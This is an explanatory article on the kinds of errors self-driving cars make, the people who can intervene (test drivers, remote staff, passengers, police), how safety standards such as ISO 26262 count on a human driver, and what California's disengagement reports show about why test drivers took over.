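# The errors self-driving cars are expected to make, and when a human must step in

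## How a self-driving car works and who can take over

A self-driving car uses hardware and software to do some or all of the steering, braking and watching of the road that a human driver would otherwise do. The name covers very different machines, from a private car whose owner must keep watching the road to a taxi with nobody at the wheel. For that reason, the engineers' association SAE International advises against the word "self-driving" in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), though people still use it.

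For example, a driverless taxi carrying one passenger across a city comes to roadworks that are not on its map. Cones close its lane, and the only way round crosses the centre line. The software finds no path that its rules allow, so the car stops and requests help. The passenger can see the gap but cannot steer the car. A worker in a distant office can look through the car's cameras and mark out a path round the cones, as happens at the end of a similar example in the SAE document. A police officer at the site can wave the car on, if the software recognises the gesture. The company can also send someone to drive the car away.

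If the software instead mistakes the closed lane for an open one, the car drives on and sends no request. The distant worker may be busy with another car, and the passenger may be reading. Either might still be able to stop the car, but neither knows there is a reason to.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how engineers have traditionally split driving into a chain of stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, while satellite positioning and motion sensors help place the car on a map. Perception software uses the data to identify objects, along with their positions and speeds, and to work out where the car could drive. Prediction software estimates where each road user will be over the next several seconds. Planning software then chooses the car's path and speed, and control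 software converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

An empty bag lying in the lane, another of SAE International's examples, shows how an error passes through these stages. Suppose the sensors pick up the bag correctly, and perception gets its size right but doesn't recognize that it is empty. The car can then stop for the bag even though every later stage works as designed. A person can correct this mistake in a moment by looking at the camera picture. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this build-up of errors from stage to stage among the weaknesses of the modular design. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that a perception module may do well on detection scores that are only weakly connected with good planning.

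In "end-to-end" systems, the stages are less distinct. Developers train one large neural network, or several coupled ones, on the whole task at once, turning camera images into steering and acceleration. When the output is poor, training adjusts everything that produced it, including the parts of the network that handle perception. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two training phases. The network first learns to copy recorded human driving, which makes it smooth in common situations but weak in rare ones, because the recordings contain few of them. Developers then use reinforcement learning, often in simulation, to reward outcomes such as wider safety margins and fewer human interventions. Moments when a driver corrected the car can also serve as training material, so one driver's correction may help prevent the same error for later drivers. Tesla adopted this design in 2024 with version 12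 of Full Self-Driving, its supervised system, and removed thousands of lines of hand-written code.

Engineers find it harder to see why a car did something when its network runs straight from vision to action. According to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds*, such networks offer no principled way to inspect their reasoning. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, made a related complaint in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." Waymo competes with companies that rely on single end-to-end systems, which may bias his view.

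Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design. Waymo trains the system end to end, but the system also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts, and a separate layer checks each planned path. A vision-language model, which links images with general knowledge, helps with unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear lane, this model can signal the car to turn round or take another route. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the two companies' designs closer than their reputations suggest.

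A driver with a foot over the brake sees none of this. The design matters more to the engineer who later has to find the cause of an error. It also affects whether one part of the system can detect another part's mistake. Without that ability, the car in the closed lane will never request help.

### Who must notice and who must respond

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. For errors, the most important difference between the levels is who must notice that something is going wrong and who must respond.

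At Levels 0, 1 and 2, the driver must watch the road. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature controls both, but the driver must still correct the feature's mistakes without waiting for a warning, however capable the software is.

From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving while engaged. At Level 3, the system must detect when it is near its limits and signal to a human, who must then respond. This person need not watch the road but has to stay awake and able to drive, and should react to a failure that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre. At Level 4, the system must detect the problem and deal with it, within the conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no limit on conditions, and no company has reached it.

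Manufacturers assign these levels based on what they intend the system to do, not on measurements. A prototype meant for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the person expected to respond. The level therefore identifies who is supposed to catch an error, not whether they will. At Level 4, the definitions don't require any passenger or remote worker to notice a mistake that the system itself fails to detect.

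A system's *operating conditions* (engineers say "operational design domain") are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which its makers designed it. For example, SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines are worn away for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using a map or the car ahead as a guide. If they disappear for longer, it issues a *takeover request*, a signal that the driver must resume driving within a set time, and keeps driving for at least several more seconds. If the driver does nothing, some cars brake to a stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights.

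An *override* is a human action that replaces or stops what the system is doing, whether or not the system asked for it. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 have to accept an override immediately. A Level 4 system may delay it, for instance until the car is through a tight bend. A *disengagement* is the end of automated driving during a test, whether the car or the test driver ends it.

When a car cannot continue its trip, it tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which it is usually stopped. It may stop on the hard shoulder or in a lane of traffic. In *remote assistance*, a distant worker gives advice or confirms a plan while the car keeps driving itself. In *remote driving*, the worker steers, brakes and accelerates.

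### What is on the road in late 2026

Private buyers mostly get supervised driving. Tesla already sells it, and Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Rivian and Nvidia have published plans for similar systems. Level 3 has lost ground. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz withdrew its Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams in favour of a Level 2 successor.

Driverless taxi services are growing fast, and Waymo leads in the United States. It had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). By October it had about 4,000 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Its interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026) would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The service reached 14 cities in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service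 to 3 major US cities*, 2026). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or roughly 357,000 a week (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Tesla has run robotaxis in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, and Aurora operates driverless lorries.

### The people who can step in

Much of what the public knows about remote staff comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the industry. He wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and his office collected their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The other roles largely follow SAE International's definitions.

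| Person | What they can see | What they can control | How fast they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver in a car under trial | The road and the car's behaviour | Steering, brakes, accelerator | At once, if already watching |
| Supervising owner (Level 2) | The road and the car's behaviour | Steering, brakes, accelerator | At once, if already watching; a warning may never come |
| Level 3 driver | Perhaps only a screen or a book until the takeover request, then the road | Steering, brakes, accelerator | Within the several seconds that the car allows |
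| Passenger in a driverless car | The cabin and the view from the windows | In some cars, a demand to stop | When the system finds a place to stop, or stops in its lane |
| Remote worker | Pictures from the car's cameras and other sensors | Usually advice only; at Tesla, remote driving at up to 10 mph | After joining the session and reading the scene, plus roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds each way on the link |
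| Fleet operator | The state of its cars | Dispatch, withdrawal from service, a field crew | As soon as the crew can reach the car |
| Police or fire crew | The whole scene at first hand | Gestures, spoken orders, a call to the company | When the software recognises the signal or the company responds |

Only a person in the driver's seat has a direct view, full control and a chance of acting within a second, and they have that chance only while paying attention. A passenger may notice trouble sooner than remote staff, but Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles without passengers.

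Remote work varies between companies. Aurora's specialists can only send a lorry information or advice. If nobody answers its request, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A Motional car stops and proposes a plan, which the remote agent approves or replaces, for example with two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. According to Motional's letter to Markey, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, a drop that the company credits to better lane changing and avoidance. These percentages don't show how often staff step in, and all seven companies declined to give Markey that figure.

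The companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office points to a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker.

The delays in the table are for the link between the car and the remote worker. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. At 30 mph a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the picture on the worker's screen is out of date by that distance, and the answer still has to travel back. This hardly matters for a car standing in front of cones, but it could matter a great deal in remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The wait for the worker is probably longer than the delay on the link, because the worker has to be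 free, open the session and make sense of the scene. Markey asked how long that takes, but the figures his office published don't include it.

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. They answer requests and do not watch any car continuously. They can help a taxi that has stopped at roadworks and sent a request, but if a taxi drives into a closed lane without sending one, they will not know until something else alerts them.

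Police and fire crews may see exactly what is wrong but have no direct way to correct it. SAE International gives the example of an officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign. This does not make the officer a remote driver, because the announcement is only a condition that the car's software may or may not pick up. Otherwise, the crew has to go through the company. At Waymo, that means contacting the Event Response Team, a US-based group that deals with collisions and emergency services. Of all Waymo's remote staff, only this team could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

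## The errors engineers expect, and how safety standards count on a human

A car that drives into a lane closed off by cones without requesting help may have a broken camera, or the camera may work but the software may never have learned what cones arranged that way mean. The car industry has a separate safety standard for each problem. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic parts that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers systems in which nothing is broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation, and it also covers foreseeable misuse.

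ISO 26262 also lets engineers count on the driver. If a person at the wheel could probably prevent the crash, the parts can meet a less demanding standard. In a car without a driver, engineers have to replace that safeguard with something else.

### The main kinds of error

A *component fault* is a breakdown in a part such as a sensor, a wire or a computer. Analysts working for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, studied a generic lane-centring system, which steers a car to keep it between the lines. They listed 1,005 possible causes of an unsafe action by the system or its driver. In one, the connection from the lane sensors cuts in and out, so the computer can't determine the car's position. In another, electrical interference corrupts the speed signal and the computer steers by the wrong amount. Only 29 of the causes were software errors, though the list doesn't show how often any cause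 occurs.

A *performance limitation* is an error that occurs even though nothing is broken. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) describe a Level 3 motorway system driving in good weather, within its operating conditions, when glare overwhelms its front camera. The glare is a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns the limitation into dangerous behaviour. They identified 59 possible triggers in one generic design. Some come from the design's workarounds. For example, when lane lines are missing, the system can follow the car ahead, which becomes dangerous if that car swerves. Other triggers, such as a crosswind or black ice, are invisible to a camera. To catch those, Becker and colleagues suggest comparing the path the software planned with the path the car took. They did not test this on a car,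 so nobody has shown that it would catch the error in time.

They found 22 more triggers in *foreseeable misuse*, such as a driver misunderstanding what the system can do or not knowing how to respond to a warning. The experts they interviewed excluded deliberate abuse, such as fixing an object to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. This exclusion is awkward, since a maker who has heard of the trick can foresee it.

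Other errors start outside the car. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists things that developers should check before they trust a driverless car. These include attacks, in which someone sends the car malicious commands or tampers with the roadside equipment or other vehicles that it relies on. Graffiti on a sign can also mislead a camera that helps set the car's speed, according to the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020).

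A car may also *leave its operating conditions*. It may start to snow on a car designed for dry roads, or officials may impose temporary traffic rules for a hurricane evacuation. Koopman and Fratrik want the system to recognise when it has left the conditions its developers validated it in, and to respond safely. They warn that conditions can change dramatically over a short distance. Finally, the car may *lose an outside service*. Its map may be out of date, or it may have no signal when it needs to reach a remote worker.

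A self-driving car can do harm by stopping. Koopman and Widen (2024) point to driverless taxis in San Francisco that interfered with emergency crews, in some cases because the taxi had immobilised itself to reduce the risk of a crash. An engineer who looks only for collisions will miss this harm, so Koopman and Widen propose broader definitions of safety than those in the current standards.

### Where the error starts and whether the car detects it

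The table gives an example or two of each kind of error. The last two columns are judgements about typical designs, and a particular car may do better or worse.

| Kind of error | Example | Stage where it starts | Does the car detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | Interference corrupts the speed signal | Control | Often, if a second sensor gives a different speed |
| Performance limitation | Glare hides a lane line | Perception | Only if the software recognises that its view is poor |
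| Performance limitation | The software expects a pedestrian to wait, but the pedestrian steps out | Prediction | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| Foreseeable misuse | A supervising driver reads a phone | None; the human part of the system fails | Only if the car monitors the driver |
| Attack | Someone alters a speed-limit sign | Perception | Rarely, unless the map shows a different limit |
| Leaving the operating conditions | An evacuation reverses the direction of a lane | Planning | Only if the software checks for temporary rules |
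| Loss of an outside service | The link to remote staff drops | Planning, if the car needs advice to go on | Usually at once |
| Loss of an outside service | The map is out of date | Planning | Often not until the car reaches the changed road |

A *silent failure* is an error that the system does not detect, so the car gives no warning and requests no help. Perception errors are especially likely to stay silent because the later stages use perception's output. If a parked lorry is missing from the list of objects, the planning software treats a path straight through it as clear.

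A control error may make the car lurch to one side, which the person in the driver's seat can notice at once. With a perception error, the only sign may be that the car fails to brake, which is harder to notice because the car keeps driving as before.

Engineers can also work backward from a dangerous movement of the whole car. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2025) describes a method for deriving the sequences of errors in individual modules that could produce that movement. The method works only if the design has identifiable modules, so it doesn't suit a single end-to-end network.

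### Four ways to classify a missed speed sign

Suppose graffiti covers a 30 mph sign, and a car whose cruise control reads signs continues at 50. Researchers have published several taxonomies that would classify this error quite differently.

Koopman and Fratrik's checklist for testing covers operating conditions, objects and events, the car's manoeuvres, and faults. A missed sign is a failure to detect an object, but it can also involve the other areas, because the car might miss the sign while changing lanes in fog with mud on its camera. Developers have to deal with every such combination or exclude it from the car's intended use.

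In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) classify the things that contribute to a crash. They first separate the car and its driver from everything outside, so the graffiti counts as an outside factor. They drafted their three categories and 15 classes using a database of 588 crash records, then tested them on 117 later collision reports from California. The records clustered around a few causes, so the researchers added unusual events from news stories and their own experience. Crash records also leave out errors that a test driver catches in time to prevent a crash.

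In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) classify failures by a function's output. The car industry's handbook lists seven ways for a function to fail. It may not happen at all, happen only partly, decline over time, come and go, happen without a command, go too far, or come late. Campean and colleagues add that it may come early. Their case study is a cruise control that reads speed signs and outputs the speed limit and the distance to the sign. A covered sign produces no limit, so the failure is "no function". If the camera reads the limit correctly but overestimates the distance, the function has gone too far, and the car slows down late. Drivers of real cars with this feature have complained about missed signs and about harsh braking when the system detects a limit that is too low. The braking is obvious to the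 driver, but a driver who misses the same sign as the system has no reason to intervene.

Other researchers start from the person using the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study how people work with automation in settings such as nuclear plants, distinguish three types of failure: those of a single component, those in how components and software interact, and those in how the automation works with its human operators, for instance when it enters a mode they don't know about. Roberts applied this scheme to driving in a 2024 commentary. According to Skraaning and Jamieson's summary, Roberts asks whether a failure comes from a limitation or a malfunction, whether the driver can notice it, and whether it comes from the system alone or from its interaction with the human. The missed sign would be a failure of the system that the driver may not notice.

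The terms "malfunction" and "limitation" don't always mean what they do in the standards. Roberts counts a car steering off course because of poor lane markings as a malfunction, while ISO 21448 would class it as a performance limitation. Roberts also expects most limitations to come with a warning, but in the glare example the software could give one only if it recognised the glare.

These distinctions affect what researchers test. Skraaning and Jamieson report that Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on driving automation and found that 88% used the same type of failure, in which the automation enters an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used failures in the interaction of components and software. So there is little experimental evidence on how drivers cope with some of the errors engineers expect. A more sceptical commentary, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation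 Failure* (2024), argues that taxonomies may not directly help anyone prevent failures but could help testers find hazards.

### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazard on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the part fails. *Controllability* runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. It is an estimate of how likely the people involved are to avoid harm by reacting in time. They are usually drivers, but can include passengers and people near the car.

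The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. Level A has the lightest special requirements and level D the strictest. "QM" means ordinary quality management is enough. For hazards of the highest severity, S3, the levels are as follows:

| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
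| E1: very low probability | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low probability | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium probability | A | B | C |
| E4: high probability | B | C | D |

A shortcut for finding the level is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. This also works for S1 and S2. One step of controllability therefore counts as much as one step of severity, so a hazard that could kill can end up at a low level if a driver would easily deal with it.

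NHTSA's analysts applied the method to a lane-centring system that steers too little, so the car drifts out of its lane. In one scenario, the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway and hits a rigid object beside the road. Such a crash could easily be fatal, so its severity is rated S3. Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this kind of driving, so exposure is rated E4.

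At S3 and E4, the hazard is rated C1 and gets level B if an attentive driver feels the drift and turns the wheel. If the driver would normally regain control, but less easily, the rating is C2 and the level rises to C. If the driver is not paying attention, the rating is C3 and the level is D. The road, the speed and the faulty part are the same in each case, so the rise from B to D comes only from losing the driver's help.

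The analysts also gave this hazard level D at Levels 3, 4 and 5. At Level 3, they doubted that an alert would always give the driver enough time. At Levels 4 and 5, some designs have no steering wheel or pedals, and no rule required a backup system that could take over, so they assumed the worst controllability rating, C3. Koopman and Wagner (2016) had already asked what controllability to assign to full autonomy in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. C3 is a cautious answer, but a car with an excellent backup system gets the same rating as a car with none.

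With an attentive driver, the analysts lowered the level from D to B for four of their five hazards, including a sudden loss of lane centring. They kept the fifth, in which the lane-centring system steers too much, at D even with an attentive driver.

The time drivers need to respond explains much of this. The analysts cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning sound or vibration, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 330 metres in 10 seconds.

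The ratings are less exact than they look in the table. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, C2 means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, but engineers still have to make many assumptions to reach a rating. Helen Monkhouse, the safety engineer who wrote the University of York article, calls the assessments subjective and describes lively debates with colleagues about whether a driver could control a given situation.

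### The driver's unwritten duties

The idea of controllability is older than automated driving. In a doctoral thesis, Monkhouse traces it to British guidelines for vehicle software published in 1994. Monkhouse also finds three unstated assumptions in ISO 26262: that the driver is always part of the control loop, is fully aware of the surroundings, and can cope if a failed system switches itself off.

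NHTSA's analysts describe a design with two computers that compare results and shut the system down when they disagree. This is enough if someone can take the wheel. Without a driver, a shutdown would leave nobody steering, so the system has to keep working after its first fault, which takes more duplicated parts. The analysts found a similar problem in supervised driving. If a car responds to an inattentive driver by turning off its lane centring, there may be a moment when neither the car nor the driver is steering.

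The same assumption affects ordinary parts that have nothing to do with automation. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, list things that engineers have expected drivers to do:

- press hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails;
- keep control after a tyre bursts;
- bring the car to a stop by whatever light there is after the headlights fail;
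- find a way forward after debris has smashed the windscreen.

A company that adds a self-driving system to an existing car takes on all these duties. It may not know what they are, because the original manufacturer may not share its safety analysis. Koopman, Kane and Black recommend that the company analyse the car's parts itself and plan for defects that have already occurred in comparable cars, such as a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction of travel.

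*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to replace the missing driver. Several of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck. The first measure, *transferability*, is the car's ability to switch to its own backup and reach a minimal risk condition before the fault becomes dangerous. It has four classes, from T0, where the backup takes over seamlessly, to T3, where no backup works. The second, *predictability*, is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do. It matters because they may still have to get out of the car's way.

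Shinde and colleagues' most useful idea is probably to compare the backup as designed with the backup possible at a particular place. Suppose engineers rate a lorry T1 because it can pull onto the hard shoulder after a fault. Where parked vehicles block the shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which might be T2. Because of this one-class gap, the company must qualify its claim, do more testing or keep the lorry off such roads. They leave the pass marks to be set for each type of vehicle and situation, so two companies could claim the same class on very different evidence.

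### Why testing never finds every rare situation

All these methods work best on errors that someone has already thought of. Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether the car can handle them safely. The dangerous group is the situations that are both unknown and unsafe. When testing or analysis reveals one, engineers can change the design or restrict where the car drives, then show that the fix works. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that this group will probably never be empty.

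Engineers call the rare situations the *long tail*. Each is unlikely, but there are many of them. As an invented example, suppose a car handles 1,000 kinds of rare situation dangerously and meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. Together they cause 100 dangerous errors per million miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles will meet only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. Even if engineers fix every one of those perfectly, the rate falls only to about 90 errors per million miles. After 10 million miles of testing, about 370 kinds would still be undiscovered.

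Rare situations are even harder to find in practice, because some are far rarer than others and testing finds the common ones first. Combinations add to the problem. If each of the four areas in Koopman and Fratrik's checklist had just 50 entries, there would be 6.25 million combinations. A company with a large fleet can't dismiss a rare situation as unlikely, because a fleet that drives a million miles a day would meet a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles about every ten days.

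A clean test record does not rule out rare dangerous errors. A car that makes one dangerous error per million miles on average still has about a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without making any. A developer would therefore need roughly 3 million miles without such an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per million. A major software change could make those miles less relevant.

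Simulation is quicker and cheaper, and engineers can generate many variations of one strange event from the road. But they have to think of the event or encounter it first. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) apply the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, which holds that a system that passes a set of tests after repeated fixes is free only of the bugs those tests can find, so it may still fail in a slightly different situation.

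Training data have the same gap, and Rabe (2026) notes that ISO 21448 still gives no explicit support for managing datasets.

### When an override helps

A human might catch some of the errors that testing misses. But a human can also brake for no reason, or swerve into another car to avoid a harmless object. Whether human overrides help on balance depends on how often each happens.

Suppose the system makes *e* dangerous errors per million miles, and a human catches a share *d* of them in time. Suppose also that *f* needless interventions per million miles cause harm. For simplicity, assume that every missed error and every harmful intervention does the same amount of damage.

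Without a human, the number of harmful events per million miles is *e*. With a human, it is the errors that the human misses plus the harm that the human adds, or *e*(1 − *d*) + *f*. The human improves safety only if the second figure is smaller:

*e*(1 − *d*) + *f* < *e*, which simplifies to *e* × *d* > *f*.

With invented values of *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, the human helps only if the system makes more than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, dangerous errors per million miles. The human cuts an early prototype's harmful events from 10 per million miles to 1.5, but raises a much better system's from 0.4 to 0.54.

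The threshold changes if the harms are unequal. If a missed error does ten times as much damage on average as a needless intervention, the threshold drops to about 0.056. Supervision would then be worthwhile even for a very good system.

The value of *d* probably won't stay at 0.9 either. It resembles the 90% in the definition of C2, which assumes a driver who is ready to react. A driver who has seen no errors for months has less reason to watch for one. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving overestimated their readiness and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving themselves. If *d* fell to 0.5 in the example with equal harms, the threshold would rise to one error per million miles. So as a system improves, its error rate can fall below the threshold partly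 because the threshold has risen.

The values also vary by person and by kind of error. For a remote worker who responds only when a car sends a request, *d* is close to zero for silent failures, however skilled the worker is.

A count of takeovers in road tests does not directly give *e*, *d* or *f*, because it includes needless interventions along with caught errors and leaves out the errors that the driver missed. Separating the caught errors from the needless interventions requires working out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

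## California's disengagement reports: why test drivers took over

Google's first disengagement report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) covered 424,332 miles of road tests between September 2014 and November 2015. The technology detected a failure and handed over to the test driver 272 times, and the driver chose to intervene another 69 times. Google attributed 119 of these 341 disengagements to the car misperceiving something, 80 to other software faults, 55 to unwanted manoeuvres by the car, 39 to hardware faults and 23 to reckless behaviour by another road user. The other 25 involved bad weather, wrong predictions, roadworks or an emergency vehicle.

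The car starts a disengagement when it detects a problem itself, and the driver only has to respond. If the driver takes over first, the car may have missed the problem, and the takeover can be the only record of that failure. The driver may also have taken over out of nervousness when the car was about to act correctly.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that, under the old legal definition, a disengagement happened when the technology detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Each year, companies had to list every disengagement with its date, the road type, who started it and a description of the cause in their own words. They did not have to report tests in simulation, on private roads or in other states, or any system below Level 3.

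### A million miles of early tests

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied the reports for September 2014 to November 2016. The reports covered 12 manufacturers, whose 144 vehicles drove 1,116,605 miles with 5,328 disengagements, or about one per 210 miles. The rate varied enormously between manufacturers. Google's project, now Waymo, had one disengagement per 2,285 miles, while Mercedes-Benz had one per 1.8 miles.

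Many of the reports were scanned pages, so the researchers first converted them to text. They then built a dictionary of phrases that indicated each type of fault, and a program gave each entry the label whose phrases it matched best. The program labeled a Nissan entry about a frozen software module as a software fault, and another entry, in which the car "didn't see the lead vehicle", as a recognition fault.

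By this method, about 44% of disengagements came from perception problems, such as undetected roadworks and sun glare, 20% from planning and control, and 33.6% from hardware faults and software crashes in the computing system. But the published breakdown of causes covers only five manufacturers, and Banerjee and colleagues excluded Tesla because 98% of its entries had no identifiable cause. The remaining four filed 1,431 of the 5,328 disengagements. Their weighted average is within two percentage points of the overall shares given above, so those shares probably describe only about a quarter of the data. The causes also varied widely among the four, with computing faults accounting for 83% of disengagements at Volkswagen and 12% at Delphi.

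The shares of disengagements started by the car and by the driver are also uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues found that the car started about 48% of disengagements on average, and about half of Waymo's. The Waymo figure is hard to reconcile with Google's own count of 272 disengagements started by the car. Even if drivers had started all 123 disengagements in the company's next report, the car's share over the two periods would be 59%.

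Some companies also recorded how long the driver took to take control after an alert. The average was 0.85 seconds, close to the 0.82 seconds an older study found for braking in ordinary test cars. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that drivers supervising automation need to be as alert as people driving for themselves. The conclusion is sensible, but the measurement supports only part of it, because it excludes the time a driver needs to notice an error when no alert comes. These drivers were also trained and paid to watch the road, as the researchers point out, so an ordinary owner may well be slower.

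Reaction times rose slightly as test miles added up, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of falling alertness. The correlations were 0.19 at Waymo and 0.11 at Mercedes-Benz, so mileage would explain less than 4% of the variation at either company. This is weak evidence that alertness falls, and other research supports that concern better.

There were 42 accidents in the same period, or one for every 127 disengagements. Companies reported accidents separately, and many were unrelated to a takeover, so this ratio is not the chance that a takeover ends in a crash. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, none of the disengagements reported for 2016 resulted in an accident.

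At least one takeover in the study did come just before a crash. A Waymo prototype at a junction in Mountain View had decided to yield to a pedestrian but had not stopped. The test driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind the prototype hit it. The report doesn't establish whether the driver prevented a worse accident or caused a minor one.

### Two years dominated by Apple

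*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), written for the US Department of Transportation, analysed 8,216 disengagements from the 2022 reports and 6,562 from the 2023 reports. Drivers started 86% of them, some out of caution, because companies told them to take over if they had any doubt.

Khan and colleagues read every distinct description and sorted it by the function that fell short. The table compares their results with those of Banerjee and colleagues and those of a study, summarised by Khan and colleagues, of the 2014 to 2018 reports.

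| Cause | 2014–2016 | 2014–2018 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 44% | 21% | 17% |
| Prediction | No separate category | No separate category | 24% |
| Planning and control | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| Hardware and software | 33.6% | 26% | 17% |
| Locating the car on its map | No separate category | No separate category | 9% |
| Surroundings and other road users | Mostly under perception | 12% | 1% |

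Each team defined its categories differently and the mix of companies changed, so the table can't show that engineers have largely fixed perception or that prediction is now the main problem. Apple alone filed 73% of the 2022 disengagements and 49% of those in 2023. Prediction accounted for 25% of Apple's reports in 2022 and 60% in 2023, which means that Apple filed more than nine in ten of all the prediction cases. Among the other companies together, prediction caused only a few per cent of disengagements.

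The share of Apple's reports that cited planning problems fell from 32% to 8%. Its planning software may have improved, or its staff may have started describing the same events differently. Khan and colleagues noticed that companies changed the prompts they gave drivers for these descriptions between the two years.

Only about 4% of the reports had distinct descriptions, and the rest repeated stock phrases. The researchers had a large language model label the 2023 reports using examples from 2022. Its labels matched theirs for about 95% of all reports but only about three-quarters of the distinct descriptions, so the high overall score was partly due to repeated wording.

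An analysis of the 2021 reports, also summarised by Khan and colleagues, attributed 69% of disengagements to performance limitations and only 14% to faults.

### The last annual reports

The newest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* compares three of the companies. Waymo had 174 disengagements in 3,346,709 miles, or one per 19,234 miles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 20 in 1,213,646 miles, or one per 60,682. Nuro, which is developing robotaxis with Uber, had 244 in 157,561 miles, or one per 646. Its rate the year before was one per 2,044.

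Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, treats these rates as a measure of safety and concludes that Nuro isn't ready. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The fall in Nuro's figure is a fair reason to ask the company what happened. The threefold gap between Zoox and Waymo is too large to be chance, even with only 20 events at Zoox, but it may be due more to differences in what the companies report than to differences in how their cars drive.

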